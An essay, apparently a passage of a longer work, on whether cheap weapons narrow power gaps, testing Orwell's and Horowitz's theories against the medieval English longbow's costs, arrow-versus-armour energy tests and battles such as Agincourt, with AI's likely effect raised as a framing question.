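# Do cheap weapons equalise power? The longbow, later weapons and AI

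## The claim that cheap weapons spread power

Many writers on war have held that cheap weapons that almost anyone can get narrow the gap between the strong and the weak, while weapons that only the rich can afford widen it. The English longbow is a standard example, since armies that relied on common archers beat armoured French knights at Crécy in 1346 and Agincourt in 1415. People now make the same argument about attack drones and artificial intelligence (AI). In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), specialists in AI and security considered whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental work, would change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands.

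The best-known form of the claim comes from George Orwell's essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in the British weekly *Tribune* in October 1945. Orwell thought that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make generally tend to be ages of despotism, though he expected exceptions. When the dominant weapon is cheap and simple, he wrote, "the common people have a chance". He called tanks, battleships and bombing planes "inherently tyrannical", and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand-grenades "inherently democratic". He added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

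Orwell's evidence was the musket and the rifle. Workshops almost anywhere could produce a flintlock musket, and he thought it had made the American and French revolutions possible. The later breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could still make it, smugglers could move it easily, and it used little ammunition. Boers, Bulgars, Moroccans and even Tibetans could therefore fight for their independence, sometimes with success. After that, he argued, every advance in weapons favoured the state over the individual and the industrialised country over the backward one. He counted five states that could wage war on the grand scale in 1939, and only three by 1945.

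Nearly all of this concerns manufacture. Orwell began by asking how difficult atomic bombs are to make, and his lists sort weapons by the industry needed to produce them. He hardly considers how long it takes to learn to use a weapon, which may be why he lists the longbow with the hand-grenade. A recruit can learn to throw a grenade in a day or so, but an archer needed years to master a war bow.

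The rule has older roots in Aristotle's *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC. Aristotle wrote that horsemen ruled the first Greek states after the kings. Heavy infantry was useless without discipline, he explained, and nobody yet understood tactics, so an army's strength lay in its cavalry. Later in the work he argued that a strong oligarchy is likely where the land suits cavalry, because only the rich can keep horses. He thought heavy infantry also suited the rich better than the poor, but he considered light-armed troops and the navy wholly democratic. Where these forces were numerous, he reported, the oligarchs often lost to them in civil conflicts.

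Aristotle's placing of the navy on the democratic side suggests that he was not thinking only about price. A warship cost far more than a horse, but it needed many rowers, and most of them were poor. He also advised oligarchs to mix light troops with their cavalry and heavy infantry. They should have their own sons learn light-armed fighting while young, he argued, because an oligarchy that recruits such a force from the lower classes "raises a power against itself". So the earliest version of the argument already allowed that the strong could counter cheap weapons and adopt them themselves.

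### What has to be true for the rule to work

Orwell's rule depends on five premises. The weapon must be cheap to buy and take few resources to use well. The weak must be able to get it. The strong must have no countermeasure, and they must gain less from the weapon than the weak do. The conclusion fails if any one of these premises is false.

Poor citizens could not serve in the cavalry Aristotle describes because they could not afford to keep a horse. Price did not hold back the armies of mid-nineteenth-century Europe, which all had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time. The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses them as an example in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He writes that the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine the three and project power rapidly, and that other armies with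 the same equipment were weaker until they reorganised.

People can lose access to a weapon even when it is cheap and easy to use. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the ruler of Japan, ordered farmers to give up their swords, spears, bows and guns, so the low price of a spear no longer helped them. A cheap weapon can also lose its advantage when opponents find a countermeasure. The light-armed crowd Aristotle described did well against horsemen and heavy infantry until generals learned to send light troops along with both.

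The premise about who gains most is perhaps the easiest to forget, because the strong can buy cheap weapons too. *Book Review*, a review of Horowitz's work in the Yale Review of International Studies, points out that the Swiss Guard and the Chinese army both have rifles, and that nobody can work out their relative power from that fact. If a village can buy fifty rifles, the government can buy a million, so the gap in power narrows only if the village gains more from its fifty than the government does from its million.

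An *equalising effect* is a narrowing of the gap in power between a stronger and a weaker party, caused by a technology that both can get. *Unit cost* is the price of one weapon, copy or use, excluding training and organisation. *Adoption cost* is the money, training, organisation and supply that a user needs to use the technology well. Orwell's "cheap and simple" refers mostly to unit cost. A *countermeasure* is a defence or a change of tactics that reduces a weapon's effect.

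The *offence-defence balance* is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending, given the available technology. People often confuse it with the equalising effect, but one can occur without the other. Horowitz gives the example of the machine gun, which helped attackers when only one side had it. Once both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it helped to produce the trench stalemate of the First World War. A shift towards defence may help a small country hold out against a large one, but it may also help a government hold out against rebels. The opening of CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) listed whether AI would favour attack or defence among the most important open questions.

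### Adoption-capacity theory

Horowitz has done the most to develop a theory of what it takes to adopt a new way of fighting. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argued that a state or group needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to change its recruiting, training and operations. His adoption-capacity theory concerns *diffusion*, the spread of a technology from its first users to others, and how that spread affects the balance of power.

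Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* defines *financial intensity* as the resources that a group must mobilise to adopt an innovation. The main component is unit cost, which falls when the technology has a civilian market. Merchants who wanted to ship goods quickly paid for dense railway networks around the world, so no army could keep a lasting lead in railways. Stealth aircraft are expensive and complex and have no civilian buyers, so few countries can imitate them.

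*Organisational capital* is the part of military strength that comes from doctrine, education and training rather than equipment, and it includes the ability to change. Horowitz measures it by how broadly an organisation defines its task, how much it experiments and how old it is. The aircraft carrier shows why he thinks it matters. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world with battleships and at first wanted aircraft mainly to help aim their guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and saw that a carrier could be a moving airfield. The Soviet Union later tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

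Horowitz uses these two quantities to predict who gains. Expensive innovations favour rich and powerful states. Innovations that require reorganisation can favour smaller and nimbler actors, because large, successful militaries find it hard to give up what made them successful. They also give the first user a longer lead, because rivals cannot catch up just by spending money. In Orwell's rule the weak rise because they can afford the weapon, whereas in Horowitz's theory they may rise because the strong can afford it but are too resistant to change to use it. It seems to follow that a cheap weapon that requires no reorganisation would give nobody a long lead, including the weak.

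Horowitz uses nuclear weapons as his example of an innovation that costs a great deal but needs little reorganisation. Even a rudimentary bomb gives a state enormous power, and the state does not have to rebuild its army around it. *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of his book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, quotes his conclusion that such weapons have "traditionally widened the gap between the major powers and other states".

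Suicide bombing is the opposite case. An often-cited figure puts the materials for one bomb at $150, which any armed group could afford. Yet the Palestine Liberation Organization, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, all leading organisations that predated the 1980s, did not adopt the method in the short or medium term. Horowitz argues that they held back because a group using it had to change whom it recruited and what it trained them for, and lost members and their experience with every attack. Many people in the older groups' hierarchies also owed their standing to other methods. Hezbollah adopted suicide bombing in 1982, the year it was founded, when it had no established methods to replace. Al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members in the 1990s, but still sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah before its 1998 attacks on American embassies in East Africa.

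Horowitz puts blitzkrieg, the German army's fast armoured warfare in the Second World War, in much the same class. In a passage of his book quoted by the management writer JJ Sutherland, he describes such innovations as fairly affordable but disruptive to organisations, and predicts that they "will spread haltingly".

Gilli and Gilli (2014), in *The spread of military innovations*, re-ran the test on suicide bombing and found that the case fails to support the theory. Groups that fought states with strong conventional forces were more likely to use suicide attacks, which points to motive. In a later exchange, Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, criticised how Horowitz had measured a group's age. He had counted back from 2006 to its founding, so a group that started in 1983 and lasted one year counted as 23 years old. Of the 41 groups in his data that adopted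 suicide attacks, 18 began after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and may have formed already wanting to use them. When Gilli and Gilli added a measure of how mechanised each group's enemy was, the age effect lost statistical significance in seven of nine models. Horowitz objected that a country's stock of tanks is a poor guide to how well it guards a police station, and Gilli and Gilli conceded that the measure was imperfect.

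A group that never adopts a weapon may be unable to use it or may not want it, and Horowitz's data cannot be used to distinguish the two. The Yale Review of International Studies objects that organisational capital is defined so loosely that an analyst can conclude an army had it because the army succeeded. Horowitz saw this danger and called for measures from before the innovation appeared, but his own measures are rough. The statistical support for the theory is therefore weak for cheap weapons, the case most relevant to Orwell's rule. There is better evidence for the simpler claim that owning a weapon is different from using it well. The history of the aircraft carrier supports this claim, and Gilli and Gilli themselves hold that organisational obstacles limit the spread of drone warfare. The safest way to apply it is to measure things that can be observed before anyone knows who won,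 such as years of training, crew size and supply lines.

Under this theory, AI's effect on the balance of power depends on how the technology develops. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz expected military gaps between countries to narrow if commercial firms kept leading AI's development and its military uses stayed close to its civilian ones. He thought AI could add to the advantage of the wealthiest companies and countries if only they could afford the necessary computing power.

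### Three gaps and five questions

"The strong" and "the weak" can refer to different pairs. Aristotle wrote about rich and poor citizens of one city. Orwell meant both the state against the individual and the industrialised country against the backward one. Horowitz writes about states and armed groups, but he borrows part of his reasoning from studies of business, which found that large firms handle gradual improvements well but often do badly when an innovation demands new routines. The gaps between states, between firms, and between rulers and the people they rule therefore need separate treatment.

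Whether a technology spreads power depends on which parties are compared, because it can narrow one gap in power and widen another. Orwell thought the atomic bomb might make its few owners equal to one another while robbing subject peoples of all power to revolt. Similarly, a small country that buys cheap weapons to hold off a large neighbour can also use them against its own citizens.

The date matters as well. Prussia's advantage lasted until other armies reorganised, and a countermeasure may take a month or a generation to arrive, so a weapon can raise the weaker side for some years and then stop doing so. With that in mind, the premises behind Orwell's rule turn into five questions that anyone can put to a longbow, a torpedo boat or an AI model:

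1. What did it cost to buy?
2. What did it cost to use well?
3. Who could adopt it?
4. What answer did the stronger side find, and how soon?
5. Whose power rose, in each of the three gaps?

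## What longbow arrows did to armour

Orwell thought a simple weapon helps the weak only while nobody has an answer to it. Armour was one possible answer to the longbow, and the French knights at Crécy and Agincourt already wore it. How far the longbow favoured the common soldier therefore depends partly on how often arrows pierced armour, and on what effect they had when they did not.

### How much energy an arrow carried

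*Draw weight* is the force needed to hold a bow's string fully drawn. No English longbow survives from the time of Crécy and Agincourt, so estimates start from the bows on the *Mary Rose*, a warship of Henry VIII that sank in 1545. *Evaluation of Mail Horse-Armour* (Jones and Herbert-Davies, 2022) gives a median draw weight of more than 100 lb, with some bows at 160 lb or more. *Technological Determinisms of Victory at the Battle of Agincourt* (DeVries, 2015) cites 23 bows of 65–90 lb and 25 of 100–160 lb. Thirteenth-century bows were probably weaker, at 60–100 lb, judging by the narrow sockets of the arrowheads.

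Drawing a bow bends its limbs, which stores energy in them. The energy stored equals the average force on the string multiplied by the distance it is pulled. A 160 lb bow pulls back with about 710 newtons at full draw. If the force rises steadily from zero over 60 centimetres, it averages 355 newtons, and the bow stores about 213 joules (J). One joule will lift a 100-gram apple roughly a metre. Only part of the stored energy goes into the arrow, because some is used to move the limbs and string.

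An arrow takes part of the bow's stored energy as kinetic energy, which equals half the arrow's mass times the square of its speed. In 2019 Tod's Workshop, an English maker of replica weapons, tested a 160 lb yew bow with 80-gram arrows. *Tod's Workshop with Tobias Capwell; Arrows vs Armour* (2021), a blog post about the test, gives the arrows' speed as 55 metres per second, which works out to 121 J. The post lists 123 J, rather more than half of what such a bow stores.

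A heavy arrow leaves a given bow more slowly than a light one but with more energy. ACOUP's *Collections*, a blog series by the historian Bret Devereaux, cites a test by Edward McEwen with an 80 lb yew bow. A 50-gram arrow left at 53 metres per second with 70 J, and a 90-gram arrow left at 43 metres per second with 83 J. Draw weight alone doesn't reliably predict an arrow's energy. Jones and Herbert-Davies got just 37 J from a 72 lb bow and a 56-gram arrow, perhaps partly because they drew the bow only 27 inches.

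### How much energy it took to pierce armour

In *The Knight and the Blast Furnace* (2003), the metallurgist Alan Williams reported measurements of the energy an arrow needs to defeat a flat plate of mild steel when it strikes square on. The arrow needed about 55 J for a plate 1 mm thick, 110 J for 1.5 mm and 175 J for 2 mm. Engineers who study the tearing of sheet metal use a rule that the energy rises with thickness to the power 1.6. Starting from 55 J, the rule gives 105 J at 1.5 mm and 167 J at 2 mm, both within about 5% of Williams's measurements.

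Under this rule, doubling a plate's thickness roughly triples the energy an arrow needs to pierce it, but only doubles the plate's weight. An archer could not easily triple his bow's strength, because he had to draw it with his own muscles. A man who could afford a thicker breastplate and bear its weight could therefore stay protected even if archers used stronger bows.

The metal mattered about as much as the thickness. *Arrows vs Armor, ca 1400* (2006), a blog post based on Williams's data, compares two plates 1.25 mm thick. Poor iron might fail at about 40 J, while well-hardened medium-carbon steel would hold until about 120 J. Most Italian armour from the late fourteenth century onwards was made of medium-carbon steel. When Williams tested a modern equivalent, an arrowhead with 100 J of energy went in only 9 mm, and the padding underneath would have kept it from reaching the wearer's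 skin.

Under the plate, soldiers wore mail, a mesh of linked iron rings, over a padded linen coat called a gambeson. Many men had only the gambeson. A post on armour in ACOUP's *Collections* summarises Williams's tests, in which sixteen layers of linen resisted a spear point only up to about 50 joules (J). A bodkin, a narrow arrowhead made to split mail rings, broke the rings at 80 J. At 100 J it also got through the padding, and at 120 J the mail failed completely.

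The figures for mail are much less certain than those for plate. Williams used good mail over thick padding, and counted armour as defeated once the point had gone 40 mm through it. Jones and Herbert-Davies shot a long bodkin from nine metres at mail over three layers of linen. Five of their ten arrows went at least 40 mm deep, with only 37 J of energy. In 2011 Mike Loades, who has written a history of the longbow, shot a 140 lb bow at mail over deerskin and 24 layers of linen. Most of his arrows pierced the mail, but none got all the way through the cloth.

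### What distance and angle took away

Air resistance slows an arrow in flight, and the arrow's energy falls faster than its speed. Loades recorded a shot that slowed from 51.8 to 41.75 metres per second in its first 0.8 seconds, while it was still climbing. It lost about a fifth of its speed and a third of its energy, which for a 90-gram arrow is a drop from 120 J to 78.5 J. The arrow regains some of that energy on the way down.

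An arrow is also less likely to pierce armour if it hits at an angle. A distant archer has to aim upwards, so the arrow comes down at a slant and may glance off. If it doesn't, it has more metal to get through. Williams estimated that an arrow needs at least 20% more energy to pierce a plate if it hits 30 degrees off square, and twice as much at 60 degrees.

ACOUP combines these losses for a strong bow, whose arrow leaves with 120 J, and a more typical one, whose arrow leaves with 80 J. The table shows the energy left after losses to drag and angle.

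| Distance | Losses | Arrow that leaves with 120 J | Arrow that leaves with 80 J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | Almost none | Nearly 120 J: likely to pierce textile, mail and plate thinner than 1.5 mm | Nearly 80 J: a good chance against mail if it hits square; may damage plate |
| 100 m | About 10% to drag; strikes about 10° off square | About 100 J: may pierce mail | About 65 J: often pierces textile; needs luck against mail |
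| 200 m | About 20% to drag; strikes nearly 30° off square | About 80 J: sometimes pierces mail; 1 mm of good steel stops it | About 55 J: pierces textile some of the time |

In the bottom row, drag cuts the arrow's energy from 120 J to 96 J. Because the arrow strikes at a slant, it does only as much damage as a square hit with a fifth less energy, about 80 J.

Devereaux calls these rough estimates guesswork. After allowing for the slant, he also adds 16% to the armour's thickness. One reader objected that this counts the angle twice, but another replied that arrows lose energy separately by glancing off and by cutting through more metal. If the first reader is right, arrows kept more of their power at long range than the table shows.

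The kind of plate also changes the answer at 200 metres. Devereaux has good steel in mind. With 16% more thickness, 1 mm of mild steel would take about 70 J to pierce, so the stronger arrow could just get through, with 10 J left over, the least he thinks it would need to kill. Soft iron of the same thickness can fail at 30 J, so both arrows could pierce it. Matthew Strickland and Robert Hardy came to a similar view in *The Great Warbow* (2005), that heavy arrows could kill or badly wound men in wrought iron at 220 metres but good steel protected its wearer much better.

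Archers seem to have known the range beyond which their arrows were of little use. ACOUP estimates that they usually began shooting at about 80–100 metres, and Loades suggests as little as 50. Waiting saved arrows, since a sheaf held 24 and an archer who shot ten a minute would empty it in less than two and a half minutes. It also let him aim at the face, the armpits or the groin, where even a man in plate might have only mail or nothing at all. Devereaux writes in a later ACOUP post, *Collections* (2025), that arrows killed few armoured infantry at any one moment, so archers needed time for the losses to add up.

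### Tests with real bows and armour

Peter Jones ran the best-known early tests, and his 1992 study became the benchmark for later work. In tests published in 1983, he had reported that bodkin points went through plate. According to Starley and Cubitt (2015), in *Wars of the Roses*, the archer who did the shooting remembered that the first arrowheads "curled up like a pig's tail" on impact, and that the arrows pierced the plate only after the team switched to heads of modern file steel. Many medieval arrowheads were soft iron, so this result applies to the better ones.

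In 2005, Paul Bourke and David Whetham set out to repeat Jones's work with stronger bows at the UK Defence Academy. They published their report in 2007. Sylvan Archery's *Warbow Tests Record DVD* describes how the tests were designed. The archers shot several types of arrowhead at plates of different quality, thickness and angle, and at a *brigandine*, a coat of small plates riveted to a backing. The team measured each arrow's speed with high-speed cameras and chronographs, then calculated its energy. DeVries accepts that the arrows penetrated plate very well, but he disputed the method in the same journal issue that carried the report.

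*When Arrows Were Sledgehammers*, a forum post on these trials, reports draw weights of 110, 140 and 150 lb and impact energies of 100–120 J. An arrow with that much energy should get through 1 mm of mild steel easily and through 1.5 mm about half the time, so the penetration is unsurprising. The post also claims that skilled archers could have killed or wounded many men in full armour at up to 200 metres. This is much harder to believe, because an arrow that loses a fifth of its energy to drag would have to leave the bow with 125–150 J to strike with 100–120 J, and the strongest bow in Devereaux's example gives 120 J.

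The 2019 test by Tod's Workshop used the armour closest to a knight's real equipment. An armourer copied a surviving breastplate of about 1390 in air-cooled carbon steel, 2.5 mm thick at the centre and 1.5 mm at the edges, and the team put it over mail and a padded gambeson. No arrow from the 160 lb bow went through the front of the breastplate, but one struck below it and went through the mail and gambeson. By the 1.6 rule, an arrow needs about 240 J to pierce 2.5 mm of mild steel, roughly twice what these arrows carried.

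That breastplate was a very good one. For *Arrows vs Armour 2*, a second series of eleven films, the Tod's Workshop team reconstructed the whole armour of a man-at-arms of 1415 and shot at it from about 10 metres with a 160 lb bow. Erpingham (2022) says in *Longbow v 1415 plate*, a post on a military history forum, that the team tried to reproduce the standard armour of the day. It protected the wearer well, except where he still had only mail.

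Almost all these tests used stationary armour, which could make arrows seem either more or less effective than they were in battle. A man who sways back when hit reduces the force of the blow somewhat, while a knight galloping towards the archer adds his own speed to the arrow's. In one test, the archer Mark Stretton shot at armour moving towards him at charging speed, and his arrows pierced it more easily.

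Overall, the tests suggest that a good breastplate stopped nearly every arrow. Thin limb plates, poor iron, mail and open faces often did not.

### Did the archers kill or disrupt?

DeVries (1997) argued in *Catapults are not Atomic Bombs* that English archers killed few men. Their job was to break up an attack, so that the enemy was in disorder when he reached the English men-at-arms, the armoured soldiers who fought hand to hand. In his account, commanders put archers on the wings to stop the enemy going round the sides and to push him towards the centre. DeVries was disputing the view, which he traced back to at least the sixteenth century, that the longbow by itself won many of England's battles.

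Clifford Rogers replied in 1998 that arrows killed and wounded enough men to decide battles. He drew on chronicles of Dupplin Moor, Halidon Hill, Crécy and Poitiers.

The first two were English victories over the Scots, in 1332 and 1333. The Lanercost chronicler, who wrote in the north of England, said that at both battles arrows blinded the leading Scots and wounded their faces until they could no longer help one another. At Dupplin Moor many Scots then suffocated in the crush. Most of the Scots were spearmen with far less armour than a French knight, so Rogers's reading fits the energy figures well here.

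At Crécy in 1346, Genoese crossbowmen in French pay were the first to suffer. They fought without their pavises, the large standing shields they normally sheltered behind, and lost the exchange of shots. French cavalry attacked next, and the arrows made their horses uncontrollable.

Poitiers, ten years later, is perhaps the most useful of the four, because Geoffrey le Baker's chronicle describes arrows failing and then succeeding. French horsemen charged the archers on horses armoured in front, and the arrows broke or glanced off. The Earl of Oxford moved the archers to one side and told them to shoot at the horses' unprotected hindquarters. The wounded horses threw their riders and trampled the men behind them.

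DeVries and Rogers partly answer different questions. A man hit in the face by an arrow might be killed with an axe ten minutes later, and a chronicler could honestly credit either weapon. Rogers argues more convincingly that the victories depended on the arrows, above all against the Scots. DeVries is probably right that arrows directly killed only a small share of French men-at-arms in good plate.

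### Agincourt

Enough accounts of Agincourt survive to separate the effect of the arrows from the other causes of the French defeat. An English chaplain who was there wrote that dysentery had cut Henry V's army to 900 men-at-arms and 5,000 archers. The historian Anne Curry thinks both numbers are too low, based on the army's muster rolls, but nobody doubts that the archers greatly outnumbered the men-at-arms. DeVries writes that earlier English armies had at most one archer to each man-at-arms. But his 1997 article gives a ratio of three archers to one man-at-arms for Edward I's campaign in Scotland in 1298, so earlier armies may have relied on archers more than he now allows.

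Henry put archers on both wings, behind sharpened stakes, and more of them between his units of men-at-arms. French cavalry charged the wings first. Most of the French chroniclers agree that the horses could not bear the arrows, that their riders lost control of them, and that many ran back into the French vanguard advancing behind them and broke its line in several places. Jean Juvenal des Ursins, a Frenchman who wrote in the 1430s or 1440s, accused the archers of aiming at the horses.

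The vanguard was crossing a newly sown field that rain had softened and horses had churned up. According to Juvenal des Ursins, the men sank so deep that they could scarcely pull their legs out. A man wading at one metre per second takes 100 seconds to cover the last 100 metres, long enough for each archer to shoot at him about sixteen times. On firm ground he would cross much faster and arrive less tired. So the mud made the arrows more effective, and it would have tired the French even without the arrows.

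Physiologists at Leeds and two other universities had four men exercise in replica armour, which weighed 35 kg on average, and showed that exercising in it was exhausting. They suggested that exhaustion may have contributed to the French defeat at Agincourt. DeVries accepts the measurements but objects that the replicas copied armour from later in the century, and that few men at the battle can have had a full suit of plate. He counts only three chronicles, two French and one English, that mention men worn out by their armour.

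The chroniclers divide along national lines on how much the arrows hurt the men. Thomas Walsingham, an English monk, wrote that Frenchmen fell to the arrows, fifty in one place and sixty in another. Tito Livio Frulovisi, who wrote a life of Henry V, thought arrows had killed or wounded most of the French knights. Juvenal des Ursins, a Frenchman, said that arrows hardly harmed the French because their armour was so good.

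The two sides' accounts may both be partly true, though each side had something to gain from its version. The English chaplain wrote that arrows pierced the sides and visors of helmets. Some helmets were only 1.25 mm thick at the sides, and poor iron that thin could fail at about 40 J. French chroniclers describe the men walking with their heads bowed to keep arrows out of their visors. Even a man whose breastplate stopped an arrow would still have to advance looking at the ground, unable to see much ahead of him.

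By the time the French reached the English line, they were packed too tightly to fight properly. The Religieux de Saint-Denis, the French chronicler closest in date to the battle, says they had lost their freedom of movement. Others say they could barely lift their weapons. While the English men-at-arms held them in front, the archers dropped their bows and joined in with lead-covered mallets, axes and swords. The archers wore little armour, so they moved easily in the mud. Many of the French probably died in this fighting, and the English later removed the helmets of some of their prisoners and killed them.

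The arrows' largest effect was therefore indirect. They turned back the cavalry, whose retreat wrecked the vanguard's formation, and they harassed the men who came on foot. The mud, the crowding and the English men-at-arms turned that disorder into a massacre. The common soldiers did much of the killing, though often with mallets, and they could do so only because the men-at-arms beside them stopped the French advance.

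### How soldiers adapted, and who could pay

Rich soldiers had begun to buy better armour well before Agincourt. During the fourteenth century armourers added plates to the knees and elbows, and later to the chest, shoulders and limbs. According to DeVries, records from the Tower of London show that complete sets of armour existed by the late 1360s, half a century earlier than historians had thought. Armour improved partly because of the archers' success at Poitiers. Armourers in Milan later sold their best work as crossbow-proof.

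Armour could only be so thick, because the wearer had to carry its weight. One suit in Williams's survey, which ACOUP describes, was 1.5 mm thick at the crown of the helmet and 1.3 mm at the breastplate, but only 0.7 mm on the legs. Better steel and careful hardening gave more protection for the same weight, but cost more. A fifteenth-century knight in a good Milanese suit about 2 mm thick could feel safe from almost any arrow, as long as he guarded the gaps. Later armourers made breastplates much thicker, mainly because of guns.

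Arrowhead-makers responded with a compact head that had an iron socket and hardened steel edges, which appeared around the fourteenth century. An English law of 1405 ordered jail for any arrowsmith who sold soft heads. Starley and Cubitt think the new head did little against solid plate but may have worked well against brigandines, which many professional soldiers wore. In a modern test, Stretton shot a heavy arrow with 114 J of energy through a replica brigandine, even at 40 degrees from perpendicular.

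Horses were harder to protect. Jones and Herbert-Davies assumed that a medieval warhorse could carry 150 kg all day. The rider, his equipment and the saddle took up 122 kg, which left 28 kg for the horse's armour. Mail for its body, neck and head weighed 24 kg, so the horse could carry only three layers of linen underneath. With three to eight layers, nearly every arrow still went more than 20 mm deep, enough to make a horse unmanageable. It took 24 layers to stop most of the arrows almost completely, but that armour weighed 56 kg and risked overheating the animal.

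A horse could carry full armour only for a short time, so it was practical in a battle where the knight had spare mounts nearby, but useless on a long raid. Even thin padding under mail might mean that a horse was wounded rather than killed. At Verneuil in 1424, Lombard cavalry on armoured horses rode through the English archers, though the English still won the battle. Only a wealthy man could afford to ride an armoured horse and keep another in reserve.

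Fighting on foot was the cheapest change. It removed the risk of losing control of a horse, and most of the French men-at-arms walked into battle at Poitiers and Agincourt. But they moved more slowly and so spent far longer under the arrows. Attacking before the archers were ready worked better. The French did this at Pontvallain in 1370 and again at Patay in 1429, where their mounted men-at-arms caught the English before they had finished preparing their position. This took good scouting and quick decisions more than money. It took the French several decades of defeats, with some successes in between, to do it on a large scale.

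Poorer soldiers gained much less from the improvements in armour. Even the royal armoury acquired only about 43 complete suits of plate or steel between 1413 and 1418. During the Wars of the Roses, the English civil wars of 1455–87, both sides filled their armies with local men who owned little armour. Starley and Cubitt examined arrowheads from the battlefield of Towton (1461) and found that makers had mostly gone back to soft iron and quick, cheap methods of assembly. Steel cost three or four times as much as iron, and soft iron heads may have worked just as well against men with so little protection.

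## Who adopted the longbow and who gained from it

Nearly all common soldiers could afford a bow, though few could afford good armour. England's enemies could have bought longbows too, and had good reason to after the defeats of the 1330s and 1340s. Yet for most of the next hundred years, England was the only kingdom in western Europe that relied mainly on its own archers. Historians disagree about whether other rulers were unable to copy the English or were afraid to.

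### What a longbow cost

Richardson (2012), in *The medieval inventories of the Tower armouries 1320–1410*, studied the accounts of the royal armoury at the Tower of London. In the 1350s its keepers bought plain longbows at 16 pence (16d) each and painted ones at 30d. Bows made at the Tower cost less, at 3¼d for the yew stave and 8d for a bowyer to shape it. A sheaf of 24 arrows usually cost between 10d and 18d.

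Crossbows cost much more than longbows. In the 1360s the Tower bought 42 crossbows at 8 shillings (96d) each, six times the price of a plain longbow. The belt and hook that a crossbowman used to draw his weapon cost 24d, which was also more than the price of a plain longbow.

English armies of the Hundred Years War usually paid a man-at-arms 12d a day and an archer 6d (Spencer 2025, *Change and Continuity in English Armies, 1453–1513*). An archer who served on foot sometimes got only 3d. In the early fifteenth century, an archer could buy a complete set of equipment (bow, arrows, sword, helmet and brigandine) for £1 6s 8d, while a knight's horses, arms and armour had cost about £32 in the mid-thirteenth century (Rogers 1993, *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War*).

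The table converts these prices into days of pay. It is only a rough guide, because the prices come from different dates.

| Item | Price | Days' pay at 3d | Days' pay at 6d | Days' pay at 12d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain longbow, 1350s | 16d | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Sheaf of arrows, 1350s | 16d | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Crossbow, 1360s | 96d | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| Archer's full equipment, early 1400s | 320d | 107 | 53 | 27 |
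| Knight's horses, arms and armour, mid-1200s | 7,680d | 2,560 | 1,280 | 640 |

The bow was a small part of an archer's expenses. Rogers calculates that a crossbowman who wore a padded jacket instead of a brigandine could equip himself for as little as 15s 4d, less than the archer spent. So a ruler who could afford to field armoured infantry could afford either weapon.

### What it cost to use well

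A longbow was cheap because it was simple, but the archer had to supply all the strength to draw it. Drawing a bow 32 inches rather than 28 stores about 30% more energy and takes about 14% more force, if the force rises steadily. The *Mary Rose* carried many heavy bows, and some of the men who drowned aboard had a bone at the tip of the shoulder blade that had never fused. Ann Stirland, who studied the skeletons, thought these men had probably drawn heavy bows since they were young. A crossbowman could use a lever or a screw to draw his weapon, so he needed much less strength and practice.

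In 1363, according to Wadge's *Medieval Arrowheads from Oxfordshire*, Edward III ordered every able-bodied man to practise shooting on feast days, and banned football, handball, cockfighting and other "vain games" on pain of imprisonment. Later kings approved more archery laws, the last of them in 1542, which suggests that many men were not practising as ordered. Under Edward IV, Parliament also tried to control the price of bows, because it thought the cost was keeping men from practising. Men trained in their own free time and mostly with their own bows, so the Crown paid for little of their training.

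England also depended on foreign yew. Kench (2014), in *Longbow Origins Before Crecy*, mentions an order for 2,000 staves from Spain and others from the Baltic. Staves could rot in storage. In the early 1360s the Tower's bowyers made only 2,200 bows from 4,000 staves, and the keeper wrote off the rest as putrid and worthless.

Arrows were a bigger expense than bows. Between 1344 and 1351 the Tower handled 25,645 bows and nearly 1.2 million arrows, or about 46 arrows for each bow. At 16d a sheaf, those 46 arrows cost almost twice as much as the bow.

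Archers' wages cost far more than their longbows. Edward IV took 11,451 men to France in 1475, of whom 10,173 were archers. At the standard rates, the army's pay came to about £318 a day, and four-fifths of that went to the archers. One archer's pay for a year would have bought about 137 longbows.

The Crown raised most of its expeditionary armies through *indentures*, contracts in which a captain promised to bring a set number of soldiers at fixed rates of pay. In 1453, for example, Viscount Saye and Sele agreed to bring 50 men-at-arms and 500 archers. A king who wanted to copy the English therefore needed captains who could find hundreds of experienced archers, and enough tax revenue to pay them for months.

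### The theory that rulers feared their own archers

The economists Douglas Allen and Peter Leeson think that politics held back France and Scotland. Allen and Leeson (2015), in *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption*, argue as follows:

1. The longbow was a better weapon than the crossbow.
2. It was also cheaper and easier to make.
3. A ruler who adopted it had to train large numbers of his subjects to use it.
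4. Nobles who wanted to seize power could then recruit those subjects and arm them cheaply.
5. A ruler who adopted the longbow was therefore safer from foreign enemies but more exposed to rebellion, and only England was stable enough for its kings to accept that risk.

Allen and Leeson support the claim about quality with England's victories between 1332 and 1428. At Halidon Hill, by their figures, 8,000 English soldiers beat 15,000 Scots and lost only 14 men. They test the rest of the theory by comparing political stability, reliance on missile weapons and wealth across countries and periods. They include wealth because Scotland was poorer than England, so if price had determined which weapon a country adopted, the Scots should have been keener on the cheaper one.

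Halidon Hill is weak evidence that longbows were better than crossbows, because most of the Scots there carried spears. Crécy is a fairer comparison. Kench estimates that the Genoese crossbows were lethal up to about 80 yards and the English longbows well beyond 100, although the Genoese also suffered from fighting without their shields.

The most direct evidence that the French court feared its own archers comes from the chronicler Juvenal des Ursins, whom Contamine quotes in *L'armement des populations urbaines dans la France*. In 1394, the French government told its subjects to play no games except archery and crossbow shooting. Juvenal des Ursins wrote that French archers were soon better than the English. This worried people at court, because the archers would have been stronger than the princes and nobles if they had joined together. The government quickly limited the number of archers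 and crossbowmen in each town and district.

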